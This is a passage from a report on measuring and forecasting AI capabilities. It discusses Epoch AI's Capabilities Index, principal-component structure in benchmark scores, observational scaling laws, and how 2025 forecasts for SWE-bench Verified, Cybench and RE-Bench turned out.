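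An individual model's benchmark score can still be far from what its ability score predicts. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Opus 4.1 without extended thinking and o3-mini at medium effort both have an ECI of 138.6, but Opus scored 40% on the mock AIME and o3-mini scored 64%. Errors also follow a pattern by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models tended to do better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

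One remedy is to calculate a separate ability for each field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how: keep the difficulties and slopes from the general fit, then re-estimate each model's ability from, say, the mathematics benchmarks alone. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. (The method scales every field to the same overall pace, so it can't show that mathematics as a whole is improving faster than coding.)

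Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) applies this to Anthropic's models. Most generations of Claude had a software score above their general score and a mathematics score below it. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general ECI. The software lead is still visible in the comparison of Claude Fable 5.1 with GPT-6 Astra.

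An obvious next step would be to compute an ECI from research benchmarks. Epoch AI's online tool lets users choose the benchmarks, but a model needs results on at least two benchmarks in a field to get a score for that field, and few models have been tested on two research benchmarks.

### The second component

Epoch AI's late-2025 component analysis shows the same pattern without anyone choosing the fields beforehand. It covers benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component explains about half the variance. All its weights are positive, and the largest are fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, so the component is much like a general average.

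The second component is weaker, and its weights have mixed signs.

| Benchmark | Main demand | Weight in second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated firm | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
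| VPCT | Predicting motion from images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agent tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than expected for its overall level. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI calls the component "Claudiness". The five lowest were all from OpenAI and included both GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o mini, so a low score doesn't mean that a model is weak.

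The evidence is mixed on whether Claude models do better on research tests than their ECI predicts, as one might expect because these are agent tests. In a straight-line fit to the 14 models with both an ECI and a PostTrainBench score, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are above the line by 3.1 and 2.4 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 are below it by 0.9 and 1.9. On 1GC-7RC, all three Claude models are above the line, by 1.8 points on average, but this is weak evidence because there are so few models and the scaffolds are mixed.

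### Is the second component real?

Every table of real scores has a second component, even if it reflects only chance. The usual check, parallel analysis, compares its size with that of the second component in random data of the same shape. In Epoch AI's data the result was borderline. In Krakauer's data the second component failed the check, with a p-value of 1.0.

Krakauer's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because his second component could not have passed the test. Five standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 5. The first component accounted for 4.50, which left 0.50 for the other four components combined, but the second alone had to exceed 1.48 to pass. When one component is this dominant, the test can't show whether a second one exists.

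After removing the first component, he also found that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks had become negative. He interprets this as a sign of trade-offs between skills, such as knowledge against coding. But the first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it forces each model's five leftovers to add up to about zero. Numbers that add up to zero have to be negatively correlated on average. He reports an average correlation of −0.24, and five equally large leftovers that add up to zero would average −0.25 even if they were pure noise.

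MATH and GPQA Diamond still had a positive leftover correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval had one of 0.53. This could mean that hard reasoning and routine execution are partly separate skills, although 19 models are too few to be sure.

His main claim, that general ability is splitting into separate abilities, depends on even fewer models. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 77% among those from April to September 2024. Each period has only seven models with all five scores, so chance could account for much of the fall.

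Predicting hidden scores is a better test of how many components to keep. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid some of the known scores and tried to recover them using one, two or more components. The error was smallest with two. This suggests the second component was more than noise, since pure noise should have made the predictions worse, as the third component did. Two components also worked best when they learned the components from older models and predicted hidden scores of newer ones. Their final method had a median error of 4.6 percentage points.

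So there probably is a second component, but studies disagree about what it is:

| Study | One end of the second component | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Agent tasks | Vision and mathematics |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | Coding and long texts | Competition mathematics and agentic search |
| Krakauer | School arithmetic and short coding problems | Hard mathematics and science |

Harder mathematics is always at the second end, but agent tasks switch ends from one analysis to another. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found older Claude models near the top of their component, as Epoch AI did, but two web-search tests and a test of cybersecurity agents are near the bottom. The lowest benchmarks on their list are also newer than the highest, so the component may partly reflect when developers began to train for each kind of task. Using any of these components as a measure of "agent ability" to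 predict research performance would be risky.

### Four axes

A more ambitious extension of the ECI, from September 2026, estimates four abilities for each model. The formula for a score becomes

score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d).

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the model's four abilities, a₁ to a₄ are positive numbers that say how much each ability counts on this benchmark, d is the difficulty, and g is the score from guessing (0.25 for a test with four options). Nobody labels the abilities beforehand. Their names come from the benchmarks that depend most purely on each one:

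- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning:** GPQA, FrontierMath, and the chemistry and biology parts of WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.
- **Agentic capabilities:** SWE-Bench Pro, the Remote Labor Index and GBAEval, all of which involve long tasks.
- **Fluid intelligence:** visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and VPCT.
- **Legacy QA:** older question sets such as BoolQ and OpenBookQA.

Scientific knowledge and agentic capabilities form separate axes, which is the important result for predicting research. If this is right, a GPQA score mostly measures scientific knowledge and is a weak measure of agentic capabilities, though a research agent needs both. Scores on separate axes can still rise together as models improve, so the result is compatible with the high correlations in the earlier comparisons. It also fits Zhu's exploratory three-factor result, in which GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench depended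 on different factors.

The four-axis fit also predicted left-out scores much better than a one-axis fit. The difference was about 1,000 points on a logarithmic measure of accuracy, with an uncertainty of 33.

However, there are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this fit. Only 6% of the cells in its table contain a score. It estimates four abilities for each test-taker from an average of about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes.

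They then added two assumptions. The first orders human groups so that, for example, a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything. This alone still left two solutions. The second is that each new release in a model family, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than the one before. With both assumptions, all ten runs agreed on the axes, though four placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently, mostly on the agentic axis. With three axes instead of four, the runs disagreed again. The assumptions are reasonable, but the axes depend on them as well as on the scores.

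Including human test-takers in the data also increases the need for more than one axis. Most people score nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, while many AI models do the reverse, and no single ability can produce both patterns. Some of the improvement from adding axes must therefore come from fitting people and AI models together. It is unclear how much of it would remain if only AI models were included.

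The legacy axis shows that an axis can reflect which models were tested on which benchmarks as much as any real skill. Its purest benchmarks have no results for models newer than mid-2024, because developers stopped running them.

The formula may also be poorly suited to research. Because it adds the abilities together, enough scientific knowledge can make up for any weakness at long tasks. In a real project it often can't; for example, an agent that lets a training job run out of time gains nothing from knowing the theory. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, but the fit did not converge.

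### Is the general factor just size?

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that a dominant factor is largely a stand-in for the model's size.

He analyzed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of language and reasoning puzzles. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. A model's number of parameters (the values it learns in training) accounted for 47% of the variation in this factor. Removing the effect of size lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of the correlation remained.

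Kearns then built a combined method in which size affects several abilities, and the abilities affect the scores along an S-shaped curve. The dominant factor split into three, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. The split seems to come mostly from the curve, though Kearns credits the way his method handles size. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same result, with 41%, 37% and 14%. This matters for principal component analysis of raw percentages, because the flattening of scores near 0 and 100% can change how many factors appear.

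He also tested how well each method predicts scores. For each of the 19 tasks, he estimated abilities from the other 18, fitted a rule to the weaker 80% of models and used it to predict the scores of the best 20% on that task. The average squared error was 1.16 for his method, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between his method and principal components was not statistically significant. Size alone did much worse than both, which suggests that general ability is not only size.

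### One ability, or many that developers pay for

Whatever the exact number of components, the first is by far the largest. Epoch AI describes two kinds of world that could produce it.

In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve a model by raising this ability, which makes the model better at every task.

In the "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Customers want models that can do everything, so developers pay to improve all the abilities at once. A company with more money and better engineers improves them all faster than its rivals. The scores therefore rise together in this world too, and a table of benchmark results looks nearly the same.

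The two worlds differ sharply on research skills that nobody has trained for. Suppose that on a new test of such a skill, a model with an ECI of 150 scores 20% and one with an ECI of 158 scores 50%. In the deep world, these two results are enough to place the test on the scale. Its difficulty is 158, the ECI of the model that scored 50%. Its slope is 0.173, because σ(0.173 × (150 − 158)) = 0.20. A model with an ECI of 162 should then score σ(0.173 × 4) = 67%. Noise would make a forecast from two models unreliable, but testing more models would fix that.

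In the contingent world, the forecast has no basis. A high ECI means only that the developer has trained its models in many other skills, so all models might score close to zero on the new test, whatever their ECI. Once a developer trained for the new test, its models' scores on it could jump while their general scores stayed the same. A rule fitted before the jump would then fail, and one fitted afterwards would work only for developers that had also trained for the test.

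Real research is probably somewhere in between, because it mixes familiar skills with unfamiliar ones. Every large developer trains models to write code and run commands, but some may not train them to choose which experiment is worth ten hours of computing time. Even in a contingent world, general scores could predict research results well while agents still fail at the familiar parts, then stop predicting them once those parts are no longer the bottleneck.

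### What would tell the two worlds apart

Epoch AI regards the Claude component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data and practice environments, which would be less necessary if every improvement carried over to everything else. This spending isn't decisive evidence either, since training on specialised tasks might still improve general ability.

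The small model from the RSI-Dojo work supports the same conclusion. After special training, it scored slightly higher on PostTrainBench than GPT-5.5, which is much more broadly capable. So at least one research skill can be trained separately from general ability. The result doesn't show what happens to a research skill without such training.

Epoch AI suggests a more direct test: find a benchmark that measures something unusual and is not in the training data, and see whether it correlates with general ability. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, come close to doing this. They first confirmed the usual pattern, a single factor with 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten standard benchmarks. They then gave ten models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use on people:

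- In Raven's matrices, the model has to work out the missing picture or string in a three-by-three grid.
- In a spatial memory test, it searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that it already knows to be useless.
- In the Wisconsin card test, it sorts cards by a rule that it must infer from feedback, and the rule changes without warning.

Models' average score on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, as the deep view predicts. But their scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices had a correlation of only 0.09 with the benchmark average. Those scores had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, though only six models had both scores. General ability seems to carry over to only some unusual tasks.

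With ten models, the correlations are very uncertain. The 95% interval is roughly 0.5 to 0.97 for the first correlation and −0.6 to 0.7 for the correlation of 0.09. Weak vision, rather than weak reasoning, could explain the low correlation. The tests are also less unusual for an AI than they seem, because psychologists have written about them for decades and the picture puzzles come from a public dataset. Epoch AI points out that outsiders can't tell which tasks are new to a model because they don't know what it saw in training.

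A training experiment would avoid this problem, because the experimenter controls what the model learns. The experimenter would train copies of one model on different skills, using the same amount of computing for each, and test every copy on all the skills. A copy trained on mathematics would also get better at running experiments in the deep world, but would improve only at mathematics in the contingent world. The RSI-Dojo model would be a convenient place to start. Testing it on GPQA, competition mathematics and a different kind of research test, such as MLE-bench, before and after its special training would show how far a gain in one research skill spreads.

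## Forecasting agent scores with observational scaling laws

To forecast how stronger models will do on an agent test, researchers have to fit a curve that links existing models' ability scores to their results on the test, then extend it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) developed a widely used method for this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They call the curve an observational scaling law because it is based on observations of models that other people have already trained. The method can work whether one ability or many underlie the scores, as long as new models follow the same pattern as the old ones.

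### From computing power to ability

Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's errors from the computing power that went into training it. For a family of models with the same recipe, such as the small, medium and large versions of Llama 2,

log(error) ≈ β × log(computing power) + α.

An S-shaped curve works better than this straight line for benchmark scores, according to Kearns, who credits the finding to a 2024 study by David Owen. With either shape, β and α differ between model families, and researchers usually have only three to five models per family to estimate them. For models like GPT-4, the developer doesn't publish the computing power used.

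Ruan and colleagues get round these problems by putting a short list of abilities, S, between the computing power and the score:

S ≈ θ × log(computing power) + ν

error on the target test ≈ h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI formula. The values of θ and ν differ between families because some families turn computing power into ability more efficiently than others. The second equation is the same for every model. Researchers who can measure S directly can therefore skip the first equation and fit the second to models from many families at once, including models whose training details are secret.

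### Extracting, fitting and checking

To measure S, Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests, including MMLU, the mathematics test GSM8K, the coding test HumanEval and several common-sense tests, and extracted the principal components. The first three components accounted for about 97% of the variance, and the first alone for nearly 80%. The first is a weighted average of all the tests, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming.

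The next step is to run some of the same models on the target test and choose the β values, α and h that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual results. A model's score is 1 minus its error. The number h, which must lie between 0.8 and 1, allows for guessing. With h = 0.8, even the weakest model would score 20%. The best value of h was 1 in most of the experiments.

Suppose the fit gives the invented values β = (−0.8, −0.4, −1.0), α = 1.5 and h = 1. A model with abilities of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4 has a predicted error of σ(−0.8 − 0.2 − 0.4 + 1.5) = σ(0.1) = 0.52, so it should score 48%. A second model differs only in the third ability, programming, where it has 0.9. Its predicted error is σ(−0.4) = 0.40, so it should score 60%, a difference that a single general ability score would have missed.

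A curve with this many adjustable numbers can fit almost any data, so it is important to test whether it predicts the scores of stronger models. Ruan and colleagues usually fitted the curve only to models trained with no more computing power than the smallest Llama 2. That left 47 models for fitting and 30 stronger ones for testing. They also calculated the components from the weaker models alone, so that no information from the test models entered the fit.

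The researchers tested this on four tasks that earlier work had called emergent, meaning that small models fail at them and larger ones suddenly succeed. Two involved arithmetic, one was unscrambling words and one was answering questions in Persian. Across dozens of models, success on these tasks followed a smooth, steep curve, which can look like a sudden jump when only five models of very different sizes are tested. The weaker models' scores were enough to predict roughly where the steep rise would begin, while predictions from computing power alone were much worse. For the arithmetic tasks, the researchers removed GSM8K from the predictors because it tests much the same skill.

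They also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the predictions for the emergent tasks held up well. Few forecasts in this field have been tested on models that came out after the forecast was published.

### GPT-4 and Claude 2 on agent tests

The result most relevant to research ability concerns AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks such as web shopping and text-based games. Ruan and colleagues calculated the components of post-trained models from seven general tests. They held out the top 10% of models on each agent test, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. Curves fitted to the remaining models predicted the held-out scores accurately, even though the remaining models scored more than ten percentage points lower.

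Each component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores, so the fitted curve can be written as a set of weights on the original tests. HumanEval got a large weight for both agent tests. MMLU also mattered for AgentBench, and GSM8K for AgentBoard. HumanEval's large weight is plausible because agents act largely by writing commands and code. But the weights don't prove that coding skill causes the agent scores. When tests are strongly correlated, changing a few models in the sample can shift weight from one test to another.

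The forecasts were tested on only three held-out scores from two models, which is weaker evidence than the paper's abstract suggests when it says that simple benchmarks "precisely" predict agent performance. If the held-out models were the top 10%, the researchers had only about 20 models for AgentBench and 10 for AgentBoard, and the curve has up to five adjustable numbers. Neither benchmark involves machine learning research. Buying the right shirt on a simulated website, for example, doesn't require an agent to decide which training run to spend the next six hours on.

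### Which models to test

Fitting such a curve for a research test requires running the test on a fair number of models. For example, Google DeepMind's version of RE-Bench uses 24 two-hour runs on each of five tasks, or 240 hours per model. Testing twelve models would take 2,880 hours and cost over $8,600, assuming one graphics processor at $3 an hour. Some tasks need several processors, which would raise the cost.

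Ruan and colleagues therefore looked for small sets of models that would give nearly the same curve as the full set. Let S be the table of all models' abilities and S_M the same table for a chosen few. They choose the set that minimises

Tr(SᵀS (S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹),

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. In a linear fit, this quantity is proportional to the average squared error that noise would cause in the predictions for all models. It is small when the chosen models are spread widely in every direction of ability. Testing five similar models from the top of a leaderboard would make it large.

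For a budget of 12 models, the method picked three Llama 2 models, two Llama 3 models, three that specialise in code and four Falcon models, some of which are very weak. With these 12, the researchers closely reproduced curves originally fitted to 47. They tested this on school mathematics problems, where scores are much less noisy than on a research test, so 12 models may be too few for PostTrainBench. The choice of models matters just as much there, and most research benchmarks cover only the newest and strongest models, which are about the worst choice for fitting a curve.

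### Six routes to a forecast

In early 2025, another team of researchers used a related method to forecast scores on an actual research test, RE-Bench, as well as on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They wanted to predict the best score any agent would have at a given date. This takes one more step than predicting the score of a model whose abilities are already known, because they first had to predict how able the best future model would be.

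The team compared six routes:

| Starting point | Intermediate measure | End point |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | None | Benchmark score |
| Training computing power | None | Benchmark score |
| Release date | First principal component | Benchmark score |
| Training computing power | First principal component | Benchmark score |
| Release date | Chatbot Arena rating | Benchmark score |
| Training computing power | Chatbot Arena rating | Benchmark score |

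Chatbot Arena is a website where people see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The votes give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. A model rated d points above another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, or about 64% for a 100-point lead.

The routes with an intermediate measure use a straight line to predict that measure from the starting point, then an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score from the measure. The other two routes use an S-shaped curve to predict the score directly from the starting point.

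The team compared the routes with a backtest, fitting each rule to older data and checking it on newer data. They used 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. The route from date through the principal component had an error of 0.082, or about 8 percentage points, and the route from date through Elo had an error of 0.095. The team still used Elo for the real forecast because nearly every leading model has a public Elo rating, while many lack comparable benchmark scores.

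Using Elo ratings was sensible, but it weakens the RE-Bench forecast as evidence about general tests, because the forecast didn't use knowledge and reasoning scores at all. An Elo rating measures which answers people like, and they may like an answer for its tone or layout. The backtest also offers limited reassurance, because all six of its targets were question-answering tests. Its error of 9.5 points is a poor guide to the error to expect on a task that takes an agent eight hours.

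The team based the SWE-bench Verified curve on 17 models that it ran in a simple scaffold, and the RE-Bench curve on eight models. It made separate forecasts for low elicitation (a basic scaffold) and high elicitation (the best published scores), except for RE-Bench, which had only low-elicitation data.

### How the forecasts turned out

The forecasts were for January 2026. The AI Digest survey is a useful comparison because its respondents made their forecasts at about the same time, for the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the 421 respondents' answers, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares them with the results.

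| Test | Curve, little elicitation | Curve, much elicitation | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 76.8% in a basic scaffold, 80.9% at best |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | None | 1.1 | 1.04 or 1.13, on five of the seven tasks |

#### SWE-bench Verified

The closest match to the low-elicitation forecast is a leaderboard on which every model gets only a command line and a simple loop. Claude Opus 4.5 led it with 76.8% in February 2026, and the ninth-placed model scored 70.8%, according to gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026). The forecast was about 23 points below the top score.

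This miss can also be measured in time. Because the rating rises in a straight line and the score is an S-shaped function of the rating, the log-odds of the predicted score, ln(p/(1 − p)), should rise by the same amount every month. The team predicted 54% for January 2026 (log-odds 0.16) and 90% for January 2028 (2.20), a rise of about 0.085 a month. At that rate, the predicted score would reach 76.8% (1.20) around January 2027, nearly a year after that score appeared on the leaderboard.

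The high-elicitation forecast was more accurate. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, six points below the predicted 87%. In February, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) listed four models with scores between 79.6% and 80.8%, each with a single attempt per problem. insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard compiled that spring, lists GPT-5.3 Codex at 85%, which would make the forecast's error smaller, but Google's table has no score for that model.

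AI Futures Project's AI 2027 scenario also overshot. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The scenario started from 72%, which was probably OpenAI's announced figure for o3. Binksmith and colleagues excluded that figure because it was the best of five attempts.

The team expected agents with much elicitation to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. insidejob and Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* both list Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April, so the forecast was only about a month off. This was partly luck, because the best score was well below the forecast curve in January and then jumped by about nine to thirteen points with one model, which Anthropic had not released for general use. Claude Opus 4.7, also from April, scored 87.6%.

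The predicted date for reaching 90% with a basic scaffold was January 2028. According to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, three models had passed 96% with the simple Mini-SWE-agent scaffold by 1 September 2026, led by Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%. The predicted date was therefore at least 16 months too late. These latest scores call for a little caution, because Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems are faulty. A model that scores 97% must be passing some of those, perhaps because it saw their solutions in training.

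#### RE-Bench

The comparison is much less clear for RE-Bench. Epoch AI settled the survey question at 1.13, using results for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google later gave that model's average as 1.04. The discrepancy may arise because the original report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), shows the scores task by task in a chart.

Google left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access. The forecast of 0.73 would have been too low even if Gemini 3 Pro had scored 0 on both. Its average of 1.04 on the other five tasks gives a total of 5.2, which averages to 5.2/7 = 0.74 over all seven.

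The number of attempts is a bigger problem. Google DeepMind used METR's simple scaffold almost unchanged but gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each task and counted the best one on every task but one. (It averaged the attempts on the remaining task because the agent can't see its own score there and so couldn't have picked the best.) If a single attempt has a 5% chance of beating the expert's solution, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%. With 128 attempts, the number used for one record from late 2024, it is 99.9%.

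The forecast for minimal elicitation was probably too low, since every later score is above it. Google's next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 1.27 in its Deep Think mode by February 2026. There is no reliable figure for the size of the error, because the forecast can only be scored against a result whose attempts were counted the same way, and none of the later results clearly meets that condition.

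The team also forecast when an agent would reach "expert-level" performance, defined as a score of 1. Their central date was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have needed an average of only 0.33 on the two missing tasks to average 1 over all seven, so an agent had probably reached that level by February 2026, about ten months before the central date. That date is inside the interval, but the interval spans nearly eight years, so this is only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

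"Expert level" can also mean several things on this test. Most experts don't reach a score of 1 in a working day. Binksmith and colleagues put the median expert at 0.66 after eight hours and the best of eight experts at 1.27. OpenAI's small model o4-mini had passed the median expert by spring 2025, in METR's tests on five tasks with a total of 32 hours each. Depending on the definition, AI reached expert level about ten months or more than a year and a half before the forecast date.

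#### Would people have done better?

The survey median for RE-Bench, 1.1, was almost exactly right. Of the 149 respondents who gave a usable 80% interval, 87% captured the result. But their question was easier to settle, because the survey asked for the best score at or below the cost of a human expert and didn't limit the elicitation. On the other two tests, the survey median was close to the team's high-elicitation forecast and missed in the same direction.

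People have some information that a curve fitted to eight data points lacks. The more optimistic respondents, for example, argued that developers would train for tasks like those in RE-Bench, and that these tasks suit reasoning models and give fast feedback.

### Why the curves missed

#### Reasoning models

Almost none of the models behind the 2025 forecast were reasoning models. The team warned that this might make their forecasts too low, and some of them thought it did. Ruan and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2024, because their evidence came mostly from basic prompting and simple scaffolds, not from heavy use of computing power at test time. On the February 2026 leaderboard for basic scaffolds, seven of the top nine models ran at a high reasoning setting.

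A new kind of model can make either part of a two-part forecast wrong. Ratings may rise faster than the straight line predicts, which only requires fitting a new line. Or a model may be a better agent than older models with the same rating, in which case the curve from rating to score is wrong and correcting it requires new agent runs.

Ratings did rise. The highest rating in the team's data was around o1's 1335 points, and Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reports 1501 points for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. If the two ratings were strictly comparable, the 166-point lead would mean that voters prefer Gemini's answer 72% of the time, but the pool of models and voters had changed. Putting the actual ratings of later models into the old curve would show which half of the forecast failed. If the predicted agent scores are then right, only the straight line was wrong.

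People can adjust their forecasts to such a change immediately, whereas a fitted curve changes only once the new scores are in the data. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the median forecast for FrontierMath immediately rose from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it.

#### Elicitation

The 2025 forecast predicted a 33-point gap between low and high elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, but the real gap was about four points. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists scores of 77.8%, 78.2% and 79% for Claude Opus 4.5 in three scaffolds. Other models still depended more on the scaffold. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored from 68.4% to 76%. Developers had probably trained their models to do much of what the better scaffolds used to do for them.

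Expecting the same on research tests would be rash, because changing the scaffold on PostTrainBench lowered GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score by 12 points. A forecaster therefore has to predict elicitation as well as ability, and elicitation has no standard scale.

Ruan and colleagues dealt with a simpler version of this problem by fitting separate curves to predict school mathematics scores with and without chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The gap between the curves was the expected gain from this prompting for stronger models. MMLU and HumanEval had much more weight in the chain-of-thought curve than in the other. Better elicitation can therefore change which abilities matter, so adding a fixed bonus to every model's score would be wrong.

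#### Too few models

The team calculated the eight-year interval for RE-Bench by bootstrapping. They drew eight models at random from the original eight, so some could appear more than once and others not at all. They then refitted the curves and recorded the date when the new curves reached a score of 1. They did this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of dates.

On average, such a draw contains only about five different models, so leaving out one strong or weak model can tilt the curve enough to move the date by years. The interval may still be too narrow, because it accounts only for chance in which models were in the sample. All 10,000 curves assume that future models will follow the same trend as past ones.

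More models would help, but only a few frontier models exist at any time. Adding weaker models, as Ruan and colleagues recommend, makes the fitted curve more stable if weak and strong models follow the same curve.

#### Starting from the flat part of the curve

An S-shaped curve is nearly flat at the bottom, so small differences between low scores can cause large differences in the forecast for stronger models. Suppose two models with abilities of 0 and 1 score 2% and 5% on a research test. An S-shaped curve through these points predicts a score of 47% for a model with an ability of 4. If the second model had scored 4% by chance, the prediction would be 26%, and if it had scored 6%, the prediction would be 66%. On most research tests, chance alone can easily change a score by one percentage point. Ruan and colleagues could predict steep improvements from weak models partly because they had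 dozens of models, which averages out much of the noise.

The 14 models with both an ECI and a PostTrainBench score allow a version of their check on a real research test. Seven have an ECI below 150 and score between 7.2% and 17.1% on PostTrainBench. The other seven have an ECI above 153. In this report's own calculations below, each rule uses only the weaker seven models to predict the scores of the stronger seven.

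| Rule fitted to the seven weaker models | Average miss on the seven stronger models |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.5 points |
| S-shaped curve from 0 to 100% | 7 to 9 points, depending on how it is fitted |
| No progress beyond the best of the weaker seven | 2.9 points |

The S-shaped curve overestimated the scores of all seven models. It predicted more than 30% for GPT-5.4, which scored 20.2%. The weaker models' scores were rising in a way that looked like the start of a steep climb, but no steep climb followed. The straight line did well, but hardly better than assuming no progress. It also can't be right over a long range, because it would eventually predict scores below 0% and above 100%.

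This check is easier than a real forecast in one way, because it uses the stronger models' actual ECI scores, which a forecaster would have had to predict. PostTrainBench is also one of the inputs to ECI. For GPT-5.5, with an ECI of 158.6, the straight line predicts 27.6%, and RSI-Dojo measured 27.8%. The close match is probably a coincidence, because RSI-Dojo's score for GPT-5.4 was six points higher than the one in the original PostTrainBench paper.

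RE-Bench scores are also hard to forecast because an S-shaped curve needs a ceiling, and nobody knows exactly where the test's ceiling is. Binksmith and colleagues put the highest achievable score at 1.5 to 1.8 within a week, and about 2 with no time limit. If scores are 0.3 and 0.6 at abilities of 0 and 1, a curve with a ceiling of 1.5 predicts a score of 1.24 at an ability of 3, and one with a ceiling of 2 predicts 1.43. Ruan and colleagues use a curve with an adjustable floor but a fixed ceiling of 100%, so it would have to be changed for a test like this.

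### Improving the method

The simplest improvement is to use a better measure of ability than Elo. The ECI, which came out after the 2025 forecast, could replace it because it tolerates missing scores. The forecast would then be based on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding instead of people's preferences between answers. The software version of the ECI would also be worth trying, because HumanEval had so much weight in the AgentBench and AgentBoard results.

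Kearns's method, described earlier, is meant to improve the ability estimates, but its advantage over principal components could be due to chance. He used it to predict scores on language and reasoning puzzles.

Better ability scores may not be enough if they leave out skills that agents need. *Towards Tractable and High-Resolution Agent Capability Forecasting*, a research proposal, criticizes both the 2024 and the 2025 work on these grounds, arguing that benchmark scores and Elo ratings may miss much of the complexity of how agents behave. For instance, in the PostTrainBench run described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 misjudged how long training would take, a skill that neither GPQA nor a chat vote measures. Forecasters could add a cheap test of such a skill as another predictor. But with only eight or fourteen models, each extra predictor makes the curve less stable, so they would first need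 research test scores from more models.

None of these changes would have let forecasters predict reasoning models. Forecasters can still notice such a break early by publishing the curve before the next models come out, as Ruan and colleagues did, and then recording every miss. If the misses fall on both sides of the curve, they are probably noise. Four new models in a row would land above it by chance only about one time in 16, so that result would be a good reason to run the research test on the newest models and fit the curve again.

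## Converting an ability score into a time horizon

A time horizon is easier to interpret than an ability score such as an ECI of 150, because METR expresses it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Epoch AI and others have fitted curves that convert ability scores into horizons, and some have used them to predict a model's horizon before METR measured it. The conversion tracks the pace of progress well, but it has been unreliable for models released within weeks of each other.

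### How METR measures a time horizon

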